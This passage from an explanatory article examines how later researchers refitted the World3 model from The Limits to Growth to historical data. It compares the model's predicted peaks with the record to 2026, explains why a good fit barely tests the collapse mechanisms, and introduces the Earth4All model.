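Industry had grown more slowly than in BAU2, and services much faster. The fit therefore raised the capital-output ratio in industry from 3 to 3.64. With the other constants unchanged, that cuts the growth of industrial capital from 3.9 to about 2 per cent a year. The fit also raised the output from each dollar of capital in services by over 70 per cent.

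Pasqualino and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign that society had invested more than expected in controlling pollution and raising food production, because in World3 such technology makes industry need more capital per unit of output. But economists also expect diminishing returns to capital to raise the capital-output ratio, so the fit is not evidence for one explanation over the other. They did not run the model beyond 2012, because no accurate data exist on the physical limits.

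Nebel and colleagues let 35 constants of the 2004 version vary, fitted the model to about fifty years of data and ran it to 2100. For most variables they compared yearly growth rates instead of levels, so they did not have to choose a year for rescaling. The fitted model's overall error was 18 per cent lower than that of the business-as-usual (BAU) scenario. The fit improved for industry, services and pollution but became slightly worse for food, and the error for human welfare doubled.

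These are some of the constants that changed:

| Constant | Original value | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Delay before spending on health services takes effect | 20 years | 38 years |
| Delay before people notice that lives are longer | 20 years | 34 years |
| Time to develop land for cities and factories | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Delay in noticing a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
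| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Initial resource stock | 1 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

Nebel and colleagues report an even larger change in the lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to 15.2. The figure of 2 years is almost certainly a mistake, because World3 uses 14. With a lifetime of 2 years, industrial capital would shrink by nearly 40 per cent a year. The real change, from 14 years to 15.2, is about 9 per cent and raises the growth of industrial capital from 3.9 to 4.5 per cent a year.

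Some of the refitted values cannot be true. One puts more than 100 per cent of working-age people in the labour force, although this does little harm because labour hardly matters in the model. The 116-year pollution delay probably comes from using carbon dioxide as the proxy for pollution. Its concentration has grown by only about half a per cent a year since 1970, because most of the gas was already in the air before industry began. The excess over the pre-industrial level grew by about 2 per cent a year. If the model is fitted to the slower rate, its pollution has to grow more slowly. Nebel and colleagues suggested that using carbon dioxide might explain why their pollution curve moved so far.

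The refitted model still overshoots and collapses. Industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, in 2023. Food and population both peak a few years later than in BAU, and food reaches a higher level. Pollution peaks near the end of the century, about fifty years later than in BAU. Nebel and colleagues concluded that resource depletion would cause a collapse between 2024 and 2030, but warned that the exact timing was unreliable. They also found BAU slightly closer to the data than BAU2, the opposite of Herrington's result, although the two studies used the same version of the model and many of the same sources.

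Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026), in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, fitted 54 constants to data for 1960 to 2020. A search from the standard constants ended with an error score of 0.826, and searches from fifteen widely scattered sets of constants lowered it only to 0.803. The standard constants are therefore a good starting point, but the searches also found several separate solutions. Population and life expectancy matched to within 5 or 6 per cent, but this is less impressive because population supplied 14 of the 22 series and so dominated the score.

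### The predicted peaks and the record to 2026

The fitted curves can now be compared with events, because some of the predicted turning points have passed.

| Curve | Peak in the 1972 standard run | Peak in the refit by Nebel and colleagues | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | About 2015 (per person) | About 2023 | Still growing in 2025 |
| Food per person | About 2015 | A few years later than in BAU | No lasting fall |
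| Population | About 7 billion, around 2030 | A few years later than in BAU | 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing 0.83% a year |
| Pollution | 11 times the 1970 level, around 2035 | Near the end of the century | Excess carbon dioxide at 3 to 5 times the 1970 level |

According to UN figures, manufacturing output per person at constant prices rose from about $1,650 in 2015 to $1,920 in 2023, an increase of roughly 17 per cent. Monthly data from the CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, show world industrial production falling in 2020, recovering in 2021 and then growing by roughly 1 to 3 per cent a year up to 2025. Output per person has therefore grown slowly, whereas in the standard run it declines after 2015.

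Data on bulk materials fit the model more closely. World steel output peaked at about 1.96 billion tons in 2021 and was about 1.85 billion in 2025, according to the World Steel Association. But a slump in Chinese construction caused most of the fall. In World3, industry shrinks because mines and wells take up too much capital, and there is little sign of that in steel.

Nebel and colleagues thought the turning point was already visible in other data. The Human Development Index had started to fall in 2019, the education index fell in 2021, and the world death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. They also noted that World3 cannot reproduce short-term shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic is the better explanation for these changes, because by 2023 the Human Development Index was at a record high and the death rate was close to its pre-pandemic level.

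Population has also grown more than forecast. By extending the trends of the 1990s, Turner estimated that births and deaths would balance around 2030, give or take a decade. Births still exceed deaths by nearly 70 million a year, and the UN expects the population to grow until the 2080s.

Pollution, as measured by carbon dioxide, is behind the standard run's schedule. Eleven times the 1970 excess over Turner's baseline of 300 parts per million would be a concentration of about 586 parts per million. The concentration was about 426 in 2025 and rising by between 2 and 3 a year, so it will be near 450 in 2035.

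None of this refutes the model's general pattern, because *The Limits to Growth* never claimed to predict exact dates. The forecast by Nebel and colleagues is easier to test. If industrial output is still growing in the early 2030s, either the resource stock they assumed is too small or their mechanism is wrong.

### Why a good fit says little about collapse

The limits in World3 have almost no effect until shortly before growth ends. On the model's original timetable, extraction costs stay flat until about 2008 whether the resource stock is 1 trillion units or 2 trillion. Pollution also does little harm at first, and Turner calculated that its 2000 level shortened lives in the model by only about 0.2 per cent. His comparison with data for 1970 to 2000 therefore tested how World3 handles births, investment and food, but hardly tested depletion or pollution damage.

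Turner argued that the close match still supported the whole model, because its sectors depend on one another and a serious flaw in one should produce errors in the others. This argument is reasonable for sectors that were affecting the others during those years. But even large errors in the extraction table could not have shown up before 2000, because the model was still using values from the table's flat part.

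Pasqualino and colleagues fitted the model first with depletion and pollution switched off, then with both switched on. The capital-output ratio was 3.64 each time, and most of the other economic constants hardly changed. Growth from 1995 to 2012 therefore looked almost the same with limits as without them.

The sectors that cause the collapse are also the hardest to compare with data. Turner and Nebel et al. both used fossil fuels to represent all nonrenewable resources. Nebel et al. compared only the growth of fuel consumption, which does not directly measure how much is left. Costa-Alves et al. left resources out of their fit because proved reserves had grown while the model's stock can only shrink. For pollution, the result depended on the proxy, since Herrington's carbon dioxide series was far below the model and plastic waste was about a quarter above it.

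Refitting the constants does not solve this problem, because different constants can explain the same data. Industry grew more slowly than in BAU2. Pasqualino and colleagues accounted for this with a higher capital-output ratio, which slows growth. Nebel and colleagues also started from BAU2, but they kept its capital-output ratio and arrived at a smaller resource stock, which leads to an early collapse. When they started from BAU instead, the best-fitting resource stock was slightly below 1 trillion units, and the overall error was only slightly higher. Because such different stocks fit the data almost equally well, this method cannot date a resource crisis.

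Refitting also does not test the equations themselves, because whatever the constants, the resource stock cannot grow and extraction becomes steeply more expensive. Costa-Alves and colleagues found errors that no choice of constants removed. The model could not reproduce the faster growth in output per worker after 2000, because it has a fixed capital-output ratio and no growth in productivity. Economists had already pointed out the missing productivity growth in the 1970s. The model also could not reproduce the levelling off of farmland as incomes rose.

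Rodrigo Castro argued in 2012 that claims of imminent collapse based on simulation models were premature, because small changes in World3's constants could greatly alter its results. According to Herrington, Turner replied by rerunning the model with the changes that Castro and other critics had made. The curves shifted considerably, but the model still produced overshoot and collapse. Like the million runs by Heath and colleagues, these reruns show only that collapse is a stable property of the model.

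Turner's conclusion was more careful than many summaries of it. He called the comparison a test of the scenarios as much as of the model. He wrote that full confirmation would require either an actual collapse or independent evidence that the model's thresholds and damage curves were accurate. Nebel and colleagues added that the equations hold only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse.

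The data do support the narrower claim that World3 described the growth of population, food and industry between 1970 and 2000 well, and that the world did not adopt the policies of the SW scenario. Data could support the model's account of collapse only if they showed the limits starting to take effect, for example through a sustained rise in the share of capital used by mines and wells.

### Earth4All

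Some of the original modellers have since moved away from World3. In 2012 Jørgen Randers published a forecast from a different model, in which consumption and world output level off around mid-century and then decline without a collapse. Randers then helped to build Earth4All, which the Club of Rome and its partners presented in the book *Earth for All* (2022), fifty years after *The Limits to Growth*.

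Earth4All is also a system dynamics model, but it divides the world into ten regions, whereas World3 has a single average population. Workers and owners receive separate incomes, and governments tax, spend and redistribute. Output depends on labour, capital and productivity, so technical progress is part of normal growth rather than a setting the user chooses. Climate change replaces the general pollution stock as the main environmental threat.

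The model also calculates a wellbeing index based on factors such as workers' incomes, inequality, public services and warming. When wellbeing stops improving, social tension rises, and governments find it harder to act on problems such as climate change. World3 lacks this reinforcing loop, in which a society that does badly becomes less able to recover.

The book presents two scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", governments continue roughly as they have since 1980. Population peaks at a little under 9 billion around mid-century, and the world warms by about 2.5 degrees by 2100. The economy keeps growing, but inequality and social tension increase and wellbeing declines. In "Giant Leap", governments invest early and heavily in poverty reduction, equality, women's empowerment, food and clean energy. Population peaks at about 8.5 billion around 2040, and warming stays below 2 degrees. Nebel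 and colleagues point out that neither scenario has the sharp declines of World3.

The population figures already look low. At its present growth rate, the world's population will pass 8.5 billion around 2029 and reach 8.8 billion about four years later. Fertility has fallen faster than the UN expected, so a peak well below the UN's 10.3 billion is possible. But a peak at 8.5 billion would require growth to stop almost at once.

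Earth4All addresses some of the main objections to World3, including that it lacks regions and continuing technical progress. But nobody has measured social tension for the whole world over a long period, so Earth4All's link from tension to weaker government is an assumption, much like World3's link from pollution to infertile soil. Matching the model's curves to data since 1980 cannot show how strong that link would become in a crisis.
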